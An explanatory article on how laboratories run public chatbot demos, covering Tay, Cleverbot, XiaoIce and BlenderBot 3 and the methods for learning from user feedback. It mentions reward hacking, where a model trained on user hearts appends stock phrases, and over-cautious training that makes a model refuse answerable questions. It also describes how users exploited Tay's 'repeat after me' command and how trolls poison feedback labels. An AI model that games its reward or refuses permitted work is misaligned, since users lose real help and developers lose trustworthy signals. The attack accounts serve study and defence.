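# Public research demos of AI chatbots: how laboratories have used open access to gather conversations and test safety

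## What is a public research demo, and what can a laboratory learn from one?

A public research demo is a working AI system that a laboratory opens to anyone, partly with the stated aim of learning from its use. The best-known demos have been chatbots, programs that hold a written conversation. They typically run on a free web page with a box to type in and buttons for rating each reply. Some ran for months and collected hundreds of thousands of conversations, while others came down within days.

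A public research demo differs from an advertisement because it has a research aim. When Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, Meta AI's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), described the demo as "not just showcasing our research; it's also part of the research". Earlier open research on chatbots, including Meta's own, had mostly relied on paid participants in controlled settings, and Meta thought researchers could not predict or simulate every conversation that way. Researchers call the conversations and ratings of people who use a system by choice "organic data", as opposed to data from crowdworkers, who are paid per task to chat with a system or judge its replies.

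### The parts of a chatbot

A modern chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities.

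After this first training, a model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question well. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts its weights to make similar replies more likely. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers also train a second model to imitate it. This reward model takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score. Usually people first compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, give the standard training formula:

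loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the conversation so far, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen reply two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training lowers the loss, which brings the scores closer to the choices people made.

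A safety classifier is a separate model that judges whether a message is acceptable and can block it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the technical report on that chatbot, describes a classifier that checked both the visitor's messages and the bot's replies, along with a keyword filter. When either check found a problem, the bot changed the subject.

Before opening a demo to the public, the laboratory carries out a pre-release evaluation, which may include standard question sets, counts of harmful replies and conversations with paid testers. As part of this evaluation, testers may also do red teaming, in which they try to make the system misbehave so that developers can find and fix the faults.

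### Demos, previews, staged releases and products

A laboratory can let outsiders use a model in several ways, which differ in who gets access and how much the developer sees afterwards.

| Form of access | Who can use the system | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Closed user study | Recruited participants, usually paid | Every conversation, on tasks the researchers set |
| Public research demo | Anyone, sometimes within an age or country limit | Conversations and ratings, on subjects the visitors choose |
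| Research preview | Anyone from the whole public to a chosen few | Much the same as in a demo, from a system the laboratory calls unfinished |
| Programming interface (API) | Programmers with an account | Requests that other people's software sends |
| Staged release | More people, or larger versions, at each step | The effects of one step before the next |
| Release of model weights | Anyone who downloads them, or approved applicants | Very little, since the model runs on other people's computers |
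| Commercial product | Customers, paying or not | Conversations, ratings and whether customers come back |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing a model on six levels, from fully closed to fully open. A demo is what Solaiman calls hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and the public uses it through a simple web page. More open releases make outside audits and research easier, but they also make misuse harder to control. A developer can shut down a web page, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and those people can remove the content filters.

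Staged release is meant to give developers time between steps to study possible harms, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The method can fail if a model leaks before the developer is ready to release it. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman's scale remains a common point of reference. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from that scale but proposes that regulators, rather than developers, administer the tiers of access. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommended a similar order, with research papers first, then an API or a trial page, and the weights last.

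The labels overlap in practice. Meta ran BlenderBot 3 as a web demo while also offering its weights, with the two smaller versions available for download and the largest on request, according to ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3* project page. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, but it was free and open to the public, so it is also a public research demo by the definition used here.

Research demos are hardest to distinguish from products, because companies also learn from the people who use their products. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots, seven internal and eight public, on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase engagement, meaning how many people use the chatbots and how much. A system is therefore a research demo when the laboratory offers it to the public as research and says that it wants to learn from its use, not merely when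 the laboratory learns from users.

### One complaint from launch to retest

In a hypothetical example of this cycle, a laboratory finishes its pre-release evaluation of a chatbot and opens a public page for it. A visitor accepts the terms of use, says that her sister is allergic to nuts, and asks what she could bake for her sister's birthday. The chatbot suggests an almond cake and supplies a recipe. The safety classifier lets the reply through because it was trained on examples of insults and threats, which the recipe doesn't resemble.

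The laboratory's server logs the question, the reply, the model version and the classifier's verdict. Software then removes names and other identifying details. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, the follow-up to BlenderBot 3, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) did this before crowdworkers saw any conversations. The sister's allergy would have to stay in, because nobody could judge the reply without it.

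The visitor notices the almonds, presses the thumbs-down button and picks "incorrect" from a menu of reasons. (BlenderBot 3's menu offered off-topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, and other.) Few users leave this kind of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports heart reactions on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant. Thumbs-down clicks may be more common than hearts, but ten other people could easily have received the almond cake, spotted the error and closed the page, leaving ten conversations in the log with no sign of a problem.

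Ratings can also mislead. Han and colleagues found that a reward model trained on hearts sometimes penalized proper refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Nie and colleagues found that user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, and they relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements.

That is why laboratories pay people to recheck a sample of the conversations, a step called labelling. To draw their sample, Nie and colleagues removed near-duplicate messages and let no single chatbot character supply more than 3% of the conversations. Xu and colleagues showed each message to three crowdworkers and took the majority verdict. In the invented case, two workers mark the almond cake as bad and the third, reading too fast, passes it. An annotator then writes a better reply that suggests a lemon sponge and includes a reminder to check the packets for traces of nuts.

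Retraining uses this pair of replies twice. First, the reward model learns to score the lemon sponge above the almond cake. If it had scored the almond cake two points higher, the loss would be 2.13, and training would reduce it by raising the lemon sponge's score relative to the almond cake's. The developers then update the chatbot, either by fine-tuning it on the rewritten reply or by using reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

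Shuster and colleagues planned to train on the demo's conversations in successive large batches rather than update the model as people talked to it, so a visitor who asks the same question that evening may well get the almond cake again.

The last step is retesting, and a higher score from the reward model is weak evidence that the chatbot has improved. Han and colleagues trained versions of a model to earn more hearts. The version trained most strongly toward this goal earned 28% more hearts in a live comparison, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the training went too far, the model ended replies with stock phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Developers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises without an improvement in the quality the score is meant to measure.

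The laboratory therefore repeats its earlier tests and adds allergy questions in many wordings. It also checks that the new version has not started refusing to discuss cakes at all. This is a realistic worry, because OpenAI found that training its model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

Some developers then run an A/B test, which sends users at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. In week-long tests, seven of the eight public versions that Nie and colleagues released raised engagement. The eighth did not, although it had passed the same offline checks. Offline prediction can still work well for a narrow target. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the reward model of Han and colleagues predicted changes in the rate of hearts with a correlation of 0.95. But hearts measure what people liked, and people can like a response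 that is unsafe. Once the new version passes, the laboratory puts it on the page and starts logging conversations again.

### What each side gets out of it

Users' questions are the hardest thing for a laboratory to obtain without a demo. A test writer may never think of putting a birthday and an allergy in the same message. Xu and colleagues tested whether existing public dialogue datasets could serve as a substitute. On messages from the BlenderBot 3 demo, a small model gave good replies 83.3% of the time before they added those datasets to its training and 82.9% after. Training on the demo's own conversations, labelled by a reward model, raised the share to 90.4%. A reward model also graded the replies, so the figures are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for how good the replies were.

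Ratings help the laboratory decide where to look for faults, and open use reveals some that nobody had listed. OpenAI hoped for feedback on "issues that we are not already aware of" and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. A popular demo also publicizes a laboratory to the press, possible recruits and future customers, which gives it a reason to open a system even when the research case is weak. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether the motive is research or publicity.

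Visitors get free use of a new system and some sense of what it can and cannot do. BlenderBot 3 let people click on a reply to see the web search and stored memories behind it. Outside researchers also benefit when a laboratory publishes the conversations, as Meta did. But visitors who report faults are doing unpaid work that crowdworkers are paid to do, and any correction helps only later users.

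Organic data are also biased, because the people who try a chatbot in its first week are not a representative sample of the public. They still resemble real users more than crowdworkers following instructions do. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), a closed study with paid workers, acknowledged that people in a public deployment take part because the system interests them, and that requests for detailed feedback might drive them away. It also predicted that safety would matter much more in public, since some of the messages and ratings would be hostile.

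A demo produces the most realistic data when anyone can take part, but that is also when a failure does the most harm. Every restriction that lowers the risk also changes the data the laboratory collects. An invitation list selects for well-behaved users. A stricter safety classifier makes the bot change the subject more often, and Meta accepted that this could make conversations duller. Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of BlenderBot 3's visitors as people who tried to trip the bot up or sent it toxic messages. A cautious laboratory would want to keep these people out, but it needs their messages to test its safeguards.

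The almond cake recipe presents the same problem, even though no one means any harm. A crowdworker who is pretending to have an allergic sister marks the recipe as wrong and moves on to the next task, but the visitor to an open demo really has an allergic sister and may not notice the almonds.

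## What happened when early chatbots learned from the public?

Visitors' messages changed BlenderBot 3 only after labelling, retraining and retesting. Earlier chatbots that learned from the public used far fewer steps, and the simplest could repeat one visitor's sentence as a reply to another. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966), an ancestor of all these chatbots, answered from hand-written rules and learned nothing from its users.

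### Replies borrowed from other visitors

Rollo Carpenter, a British software developer, built Jabberwacky to work without such rules. The magazine Lightspeed dates its web launch to 1997. According to the program's description, quoted in a blog post titled *Jabberwacky*, it "stores everything everyone has ever said" and searches this store for the most fitting reply. Carpenter told the Guardian, in an interview quoted by Planet Littera, that the idea was "a feedback loop – today's conversations building better ones tomorrow".

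Carpenter's better-known Cleverbot works in the same way. According to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, the program keeps every conversation in a database. When it receives a message, it looks for earlier times when someone was sent the same words, collects what people typed in reply, and picks the reply that best suits the conversation so far. The public version searched the database three times for each reply. A stronger version, which ran 42 searches, entered contests based on the Turing test, in which people guess whether they are typing to a human or a machine. Cleverbot had held about 65 million conversations by the time of one contest, where it passed for human with 59% of the people it talked to.

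A commenter in a MetaFilter thread, *If it takes one to know one, where does that leave us?* (2010), typed a line from Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" to a chatbot, which replied with the next line, beginning "Scaraboosh scaraboosh!" The chatbot had presumably learned the misspelling from an earlier visitor.

For example, three visitors might answer the question "Are you married?" with "ten years in June", "I'm twelve" and an insult. All three answers would go into the database, and the next person to ask could get any of them. A rival chatbot developer, writing in Game Developer, called Cleverbot "a contradictory mash-up of random human chat". Matching replies to the whole conversation helps with contradictions, since a program that has just mentioned its homework can avoid saying it has been married for years. It helps less with insults, because they fit almost any conversation.

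Even a small share of abusive answers would reach many people. If 2% of the stored answers were abusive and the program chose at random, a visitor who asked 20 questions would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one. Unusual questions are even easier to spoil, because when only one person has ever answered a question, the program has no other answer to choose.

In practice the share of abuse was well above 2%. Antonella De Angeli, a lecturer at Manchester University, analysed conversations from Jabberwacky's site and found that 11% of them were pornographic and 10% of the words were offensive, Tysome reported in Times Higher Education. Carpenter had given Jabberwacky at least one fixed rule, which was to avoid sexual terms. But a list of banned words doesn't block insults made of ordinary words or separate hostile visitors from helpful ones.

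### XiaoIce and the case for confidence

Microsoft took the same loop much further in China and added filters. It released XiaoIce there in May 2014. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) describes XiaoIce as the first widely deployed social chatbot, meaning one that people talk to for company. The New York Times, quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, reported that millions of young Chinese exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day, often after a broken heart or a lost job.

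*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft reused conversations. Its software collected pairs of messages and replies, first from social networks and forums and later from XiaoIce's own chats. It removed pairs that contained personal details or inappropriate content, and kept only replies that suited the character Microsoft had designed, an affectionate 18-year-old girl. For each new message, XiaoIce retrieved up to 400 candidate replies from these pairs and added others from a neural network and a collection of quotations. It then scored them all and chose at random among those above a set score. When a message was improper or no candidate was suitable, XiaoIce used a reply prepared by editors, such as a suggestion to talk about something else.

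By May 2018, XiaoIce had stored more than 30 billion conversation pairs, and 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations. That was two years after Microsoft released Tay, its English-language chatbot, so the filters may have been weaker when Microsoft was planning Tay.

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, later wrote that XiaoIce's success had made the company wonder whether a similar chatbot would do as well in a radically different culture. Tay was the first attempt to find out. Lee also pointed out, as Motherboard reported, that XiaoIce had never faced the kind of abuse that Tay did. This helps explain Microsoft's confidence but does less to justify it, because two years without such abuse in China were evidence about XiaoIce's users and platforms, and Twitter was already notorious for abuse.

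### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016, as a public research demo and an experiment in "conversational understanding". Tay had the manner of a flippant 19-year-old. Its developers had built it from anonymized public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Fortune (2016) noted on launch day that such chatbots were still research projects that might never become products. It also reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its language to particular people. One of the developers had told BuzzFeed that the more people talked to Tay, the better it would get at speaking to them appropriately (quoted in Walker 2016).

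Microsoft tested Tay before releasing it. According to Lee, the company built in a lot of filtering, ran extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Lee said the stress tests were meant to make conversation with Tay a positive experience. Red teaming has a different purpose, and a tester who holds ordinary conversations to see where they become dull may never try to provoke the chatbot.

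Within hours of Tay's launch, someone on the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link to its account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, according to O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*. Users could tell Tay to "repeat after me", and it would post whatever they typed next publicly on Twitter under its own name.

Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets, roughly 100 a minute, before Microsoft suspended it about 16 hours after launch. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and, according to Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, blocked users who had provoked them. In its first statement, the company described Tay as a machine learning project and said some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". In a later statement, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users. On 25 March Lee published an apology and promised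 to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

Five days later, Microsoft switched Tay's account back on by mistake while testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. According to Know Your Meme, it posted 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times the rate of the first day. Microsoft took the account offline again and never relaunched Tay. In December 2016, it released another chatbot, Zo.

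### What Tay echoed and what it learned

Much of the evidence suggests that Twitter users dictated many of the chatbot's worst tweets, though the usual account is that they taught it to be a Nazi. The Verge's reporter searched the tweets and concluded, in an article that Zeus News (2016) reproduces, that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to say. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a security blogger who had looked through tens of thousands of tweets found that the cause was "almost always dictation". The blogger complained that people were spreading screenshots with the user's command cut off.

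The same post cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, who traced the command to a rule left over from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot library. If Thomas was right, the most notorious tweets involved no learning. But he worked from Tay's behaviour, without access to Microsoft's code, and Microsoft has never said publicly whether the command was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned. The blogger also published no count to support "almost always", and describes the examples in the post as a small, non-random sample.

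Tay also posted some offensive tweets that users had not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "It was made up". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) includes a reply about rape that Tay sent to a journalist who had only teased it for failing to choose between two pop singers. Tay also called feminism a "cult" and, within the same 15 hours, said it loved feminism. Cleverbot's borrowed replies contradicted each other similarly.

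Even when no user dictated a reply, Tay had not necessarily learned it from Twitter users that day. The reply could have come from the public data that Microsoft used before the launch. The Gervais sentence reads like fragments that the software joined without regard to sense. Tay may also have stored a phrase that one user dictated and repeated it to somebody else. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives this last explanation, saying that users skewed Tay's data with the repeat command and that Tay then produced abuse unprompted. MIT Technology Review likewise blamed a training set full of nasty tweets. Neither account includes the data needed to determine where the replies came from.

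To find out whether Tay learned offensive replies from its users, someone would have to put the same questions to the launch version and the version running 16 hours later, or trace an offensive reply through the logs to its origin. Only Microsoft could run either test, and it has published neither. The public record supports only the conclusion that dictation accounts for many of the worst tweets, perhaps most, and that a smaller number had some other source. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how many of that smaller number Tay learned from its users after the launch.

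### An attack, or the obvious test?

Lee described the episode as "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made one critical oversight, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility.

Some evidence supports this account. The 4chan post shows that at least part of the abuse was organized. Microsoft had also prepared for some trouble by giving Tay safe, canned answers about certain subjects, including Eric Garner, a black man whom New York police killed in 2014. But a second Fortune (2016) report, from the day after the launch, said that Microsoft had apparently installed no automated filters on specific terms. Both could be true if the safeguards checked the topic a user raised but not the text Tay was about to post.

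Coordination explains the volume of abuse but not the fault, which a single user could have exploited. One oversight also doesn't explain the remark about rape, which took hardly any provocation. MIT Technology Review concluded that Tay's behaviour "should surprise nobody at Microsoft". The computer scientist Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, agreed that the company should have known better, since the established state of the art was better, but credited it with owning the mistake. De Angeli's figures from Jabberwacky support the critics, because anyone who looked up how people treat chatbots would have expected abuse even without 4chan.

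The most developed criticism comes from Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software's code is fixed at release, so developers can trace an error reported by a user to a line of code and repair it. Learning software keeps changing after testing ends, and its developers may not understand the changed program. They therefore consider the kind of vulnerability Lee described to be permanent, and think developers should expect it. They call for longer testing, a controlled environment with volunteers, and something like the institutional review boards that approve university experiments on people.

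Their argument fits Tay less well than it seems to. If the repeat command was a leftover rule, it was a defect in fixed code, and a tester would have caught it by typing "repeat after me" followed by a slur. That would make Microsoft's omission harder to excuse, but it would also make Tay a weaker example of the dangers of learning. The replies that users didn't dictate are a better example, but their origin is unknown.

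Miller and colleagues also argued that Microsoft owed the public at least human monitoring for the first 24 hours, and that this would have kept every offensive tweet out of sight. That would have required people to approve each tweet before it appeared. At 100 tweets a minute and six seconds a tweet, ten people would have had to read without a break for 16 hours. Microsoft could have afforded this, or could have given fewer people access. Approving tweets first would also have deprived the attackers of their audience, since nobody would have seen whether the trick had worked.

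Lee concluded instead that doing AI right meant iterating with many people, often in public forums. He wrote that Microsoft would do all it could to limit technical exploits but could not predict every human misuse without learning from mistakes. A Microsoft engineer quoted in Prospect called Tay "as much a social and cultural experiment" as a technical one.

Lee's argument is sound for misuses that nobody has thought of, but it hardly applies to Tay, whose best-known failure took no inventiveness to find. Miller and colleagues also accepted public release, but they wanted it to be limited, to follow thorough testing in a controlled environment, and to come with a plain warning to the public that the software could change in ways its makers had not foreseen.

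### A more controlled experiment

The Alexa Prize, a competition that Amazon runs for university teams, tested chatbots on the public with more of these controls. The teams build "socialbots", which hold open-ended conversations with users of Amazon's voice assistant in the United States. Users of Alana v2, a 2018 entrant, heard at the start of the conversation that they were taking part in a competition. The bot combined small talk with information it looked up. It spoke its replies aloud to the person who had asked, so users had no wider audience.

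Users continued to abuse chatbots. More than 10% of conversations with one socialbot contained something offensive, close to the levels De Angeli had found on Jabberwacky's site. Researchers could use the logs to compare replies to offensive remarks. When the bot dodged the remark, as commercial assistants do, users made another offensive remark in 92% of cases. The best alternative reply reduced this to 43%.

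## How did BlenderBot 3 turn public conversations into training data?

When Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public on 5 August 2022, it expected some visitors to be hostile, as Twitter users had been to Tay. Shuster and colleagues cited that case in their technical report, and they put several steps between a visitor's message and the model's weights. A visitor could therefore provoke a foul reply without changing the model for the next visitor.

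### The page and its safeguards

Visitors had to be adults in the United States. Before chatting, they accepted terms that let Meta publish selected conversations for research, and they acknowledged that the bot was likely to make untrue or offensive statements. According to the consent text reproduced by the technology site Input, they also promised to report such statements and "not to intentionally trigger the bot" to make them. The chat page had a box, ticked by default, for sharing the conversation with AI researchers. Visitors had to untick it to keep a conversation out of the data.

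When a visitor gave a message a thumbs-down and picked a reason, the bot responded with a scripted apology and sometimes asked what it should have done better.

The safety classifier worked alongside the keyword filter. Meta had trained it on abusive Wikipedia comments and on messages that crowdworkers had written to defeat earlier classifiers and chatbots. Visitors who mentioned self-harm or medical matters such as covid got prewritten replies. Meta had trained BlenderBot 2 itself to refuse, but Shuster and colleagues chose a separate classifier for BlenderBot 3 because their evaluations indicated that it was safer and kept the conversation engaging.

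In automatic tests of the model without its filters, at least one of three detection tools flagged 1.1% of its replies in harmless conversations, but 27.8% when the incoming messages were both abusive and adversarial. The original BlenderBot's figure for those messages was 16.1%, so the new model did worse on the test that most resembled a conversation with a hostile visitor. Before launch, Meta also ran a small trial of the page, using advertisements to attract visitors. These visitors flagged 0.16% of the large model's 9,197 messages, or about 15, as rude or inappropriate.

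### The first weekend

Within days, reporters were collecting offensive replies. Bloomberg News (2022) found replies that declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2020 presidential election or repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, and Fortune (2022) reported similar ones. *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* (Meyer, 2022) listed some stranger replies. In various conversations, the bot described itself as a Christian and as a plumber, and it called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both "a good businessman" and "too creepy and manipulative". On 9 August, the technology blogger Gruber (2022) asked who had won the 2020 election, and the bot replied that Trump had, "but only because of voter fraud".

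Visitors had not taught BlenderBot 3 any of this, although Bloomberg News compared the bot with Tay. Meta had not yet retrained the model on any public conversations, so the replies must have come from its original training text (which included a large collection of Reddit discussions), its web searches or the conversation in progress. The filters were also poorly suited to some of these replies, because Meta had trained the classifier to recognize abuse and a false claim about an election can be polite.

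Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, answered the critics on 8 August in a note at the top of the launch announcement by Shuster and colleagues. She called the offensive replies "painful to see" but argued that public demos were important for building robust chatbots and closing the gap between research systems and products. Meta left the demo running and would use the 70,000 conversations already collected to improve the bot. A quarter of participants had given feedback, and visitors had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate.

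Meyer thought the defence was fair, since few people would want a company to release a finished product that talked like this. He was less happy that Meta had limited the demo to the United States. The limit probably saved Meta trouble in countries such as Germany, which treats Holocaust denial far more severely, but it also meant that only Americans would supply the data for later versions.

### Eleven offensive replies for every complaint

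Xu and colleagues published the data in 2023, along with an improved model called BlenderBot 3x. The release contained more than 353,000 conversations, with 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback, all from people who had agreed to share them. For their own experiments, Xu and colleagues used the 227,637 conversations collected between the launch and 17 November 2022.

Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the demo's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. Two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length, which was 23 messages, and one was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20. By this rule 60,128 conversations were adversarial, or 26%, which they round to 30%. They describe the 5% threshold as relatively arbitrary, and the classifier later proved unreliable on the same data. Still, paid judges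 rated 75% of visitors' messages good in the standard conversations and only 46% in the adversarial ones.

The amount of hostility also depended on publicity. Visitors to the small trial before launch had set off the classifier much less often. After the press coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Zuckerberg. The data therefore show how Americans treated Meta's chatbot just after the news had called it offensive. People might have been friendlier to a bot from a less famous laboratory.

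Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers review a sample of about 13,000 messages from visitors and the bot. The crowdworkers found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, while visitors had flagged 0.1%.

Visitors therefore complained about once for every eleven offensive replies, and this ratio overstates how many they caught. The judges also reviewed all 2,272 messages that visitors had flagged as inappropriate and considered 46% of them good, which leaves about 1,230 that they agreed were bad. If 1.1% of the bot's 2.8 million messages were inappropriate, there were about 30,000 in total, so visitors correctly reported roughly one in 25. They may have reported some of the others under a different heading, such as "off topic".

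Visitors under-reported inappropriate replies more in adversarial conversations than in standard ones. The judges found such replies four times as often in adversarial conversations (2.4% against 0.6%), but visitors flagged 0.10% in both, so a laboratory that watched only the complaint rate would have missed the difference. Many hostile visitors were presumably trying to get an offensive reply and had no reason to complain when they succeeded. Because under-reporting varied in this way, a laboratory could not correct for it by simply multiplying the complaints by eleven.

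Well-meaning visitors also often fail to complain because giving feedback interrupts the chat. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 paid participants use BlenderBot 3's interface for 10 to 20 minutes each while thinking aloud. Asked afterwards how willing they were to help AI research by giving feedback, participants averaged about 4 out of 5. But rating a message during the chat meant breaking off to think about something else. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", and added that any evaluation would come afterwards at the earliest. Users are therefore likely to report fewer mistakes as a chatbot becomes more absorbing.

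At launch, Shuster and colleagues at Meta told the public that visitors had flagged "only 0.16%" of replies as rude or inappropriate. The longer announcement described the live trial as the most stringent safety test and referred to narrowing the gap to an ideal of zero, as if complaints and failures were the same thing. The 0.16% was an accurate measure of complaints, but it came from an unusually friendly group of visitors and was a poor guide to how often the bot was offensive. Pineau's 0.11% came from the real public, but it is also a poor guide to how often the bot was offensive.

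### Free ratings and paid ones

Visitors had rated only about 4% of the bot's messages, so Xu and colleagues trained a reward model so that every message would have a label. The model predicted whether people would call a single message good or bad in the context of its conversation, whereas many reward models compare two replies.

The main result was that Meta trained a more accurate reward model on paid crowdworkers' ratings than on visitors' free ones, using about a quarter as many. The model trained on 94,428 visitor ratings agreed with the test labels 80.7% of the time, while the one trained on 22,928 crowdworker ratings agreed 88.8% of the time. Combining the two sets, after removing unreliable visitors, raised agreement to 89.2%, 0.4 percentage points higher than with crowdworker ratings alone.

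The comparison somewhat favours the paid labels because paid annotators also supplied the test labels, and a model that learns from crowdworkers learns their habits as well as their judgement. The test also left out the hard cases, since it included only messages on which all three annotators agreed. There is a good reason for that choice, as Nie and colleagues later showed with Meta's social chatbots. When they scored their trained reward models against the choice of one random annotator, the models hardly beat an untrained one, because one person's opinion was too noisy to reveal the progress. Where three annotators agreed, the improvement was at least four points for most versions.

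Visitors' ratings carry some information. The crowdworkers approved of 90% of the messages that visitors had liked, compared with 83% of those that nobody had rated. Dislikes were more informative than likes but less consistent. The crowdworkers approved of 38% of the messages that visitors had called off topic and 53% of those that visitors had called nonsensical. The visitors may still have been right in these cases, because they knew what they had meant to ask, while the crowdworkers had to guess it from the log.

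Inappropriate messages were so rare in the ratings that Xu and colleagues added older datasets of safe and unsafe text to the reward model's training. The model's accuracy at distinguishing safe and unsafe messages rose from 87.6% to 98.2%, while its accuracy on general quality fell from 89.2% to 87.5%. Despite that drop, they used this version for most of their later experiments.

Developers still combine a large amount of free feedback with a small amount of paid labelling. *CleanRM* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this practice. When feedback is mostly wrong, a reward model trained directly on it will memorize the errors. The error rate cannot be determined from the feedback alone, so the method needs a few clean labels for calibration. Other researchers have tried to replace feedback buttons by reading what users type next. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages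 from real chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply and 17% were negative, leaving about 1% positive. Some of the complaints were about justified refusals.

### Removing unreliable raters

Some visitors give misleading ratings on purpose. If enough of them press thumbs-up on insults, the reward model learns to score insults highly. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that Meta used against these visitors. It relies on the fact that trolls tend to be repeat offenders.

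The method divides the ratings into several parts. It sets one part aside, trains a model on the rest, and uses that model to predict the ratings in the part set aside. It repeats this for each part, until every rating has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. It then counts how often each visitor's ratings disagreed with the predictions. If the limit is 50%, for example, and a visitor disagreed on seven of ten ratings, the method discards all ten, including the three that matched the predictions.

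Ju and colleagues tested this and several alternatives on an artificial problem, training a model to recognize unsafe messages from 200 labelled examples. Half of the simulated users were honest, and the other half gave the wrong label 80% of the time. With ordinary training, the model misclassified 31% of new messages. Discarding all labels from suspicious users cut this to 23%, discarding individual suspicious labels cut it to 19%, and doing both cut it to 12%, close to the 8% possible with a perfect troll detector.

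When Xu and colleagues removed whole users from the real ratings, the gain was much smaller, with the reward model's accuracy rising from 80.7% to 82.0%. One likely reason is that there was less sabotage to remove. Visitors in adversarial conversations rated the bot's messages nearly as sensibly as everyone else did, and Xu and colleagues suggest that much of this feedback was genuine.

Discarding suspicious users also has drawbacks. When all the simulated users were honest, it raised the error from 4% to 6% because it threw away good data. The method can't distinguish a troll from an honest person with unusual opinions, since both disagree with the majority. It also fails against what Ju and colleagues call a "gaslight troll", who writes only subtly offensive messages, with no obvious bad words, and marks them all as safe. The training data then contains no correctly labelled examples of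 such messages, so the model can't detect that the labels are wrong. None of the methods beat ordinary training in this case, and discarding whole users nearly doubled the error, from 21% to 38%.

### Learning from bad replies

The reward model let Xu and colleagues sort millions of bot messages into good and bad. Ordinary training on the good messages makes the model more likely to produce similar text. The bad messages are harder to use because they don't show what the bot should have written instead. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Cringe loss, which solves this problem by taking an alternative from the model itself.

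The method works on the scores behind a language model's token probabilities, where a higher score means a likelier token. Take the earlier example of the almond cake, and suppose the model has reached the word "almond" in that bad reply. The method looks at the model's highest-scoring tokens at this point, leaves out "almond", and picks one of the others at random, with likelier tokens having a better chance. Say it picks "lemon". The loss is then

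loss = log(1 + e^(s_bad − s_alt))

where s_bad is the score of the bad token and s_alt is the score of the alternative. If "almond" has a score of 5 and "lemon" a score of 4, the loss is log(1 + e^1), or about 1.31, and the model is 2.7 times as likely to write "almond" as "lemon". Suppose training moves the scores to 3 and 5. The loss falls to log(1 + e^−2), about 0.13, and "lemon" is now 7.4 times as likely as "almond". The formula is the one that trains a reward model to prefer one reply to another, applied here to two tokens.

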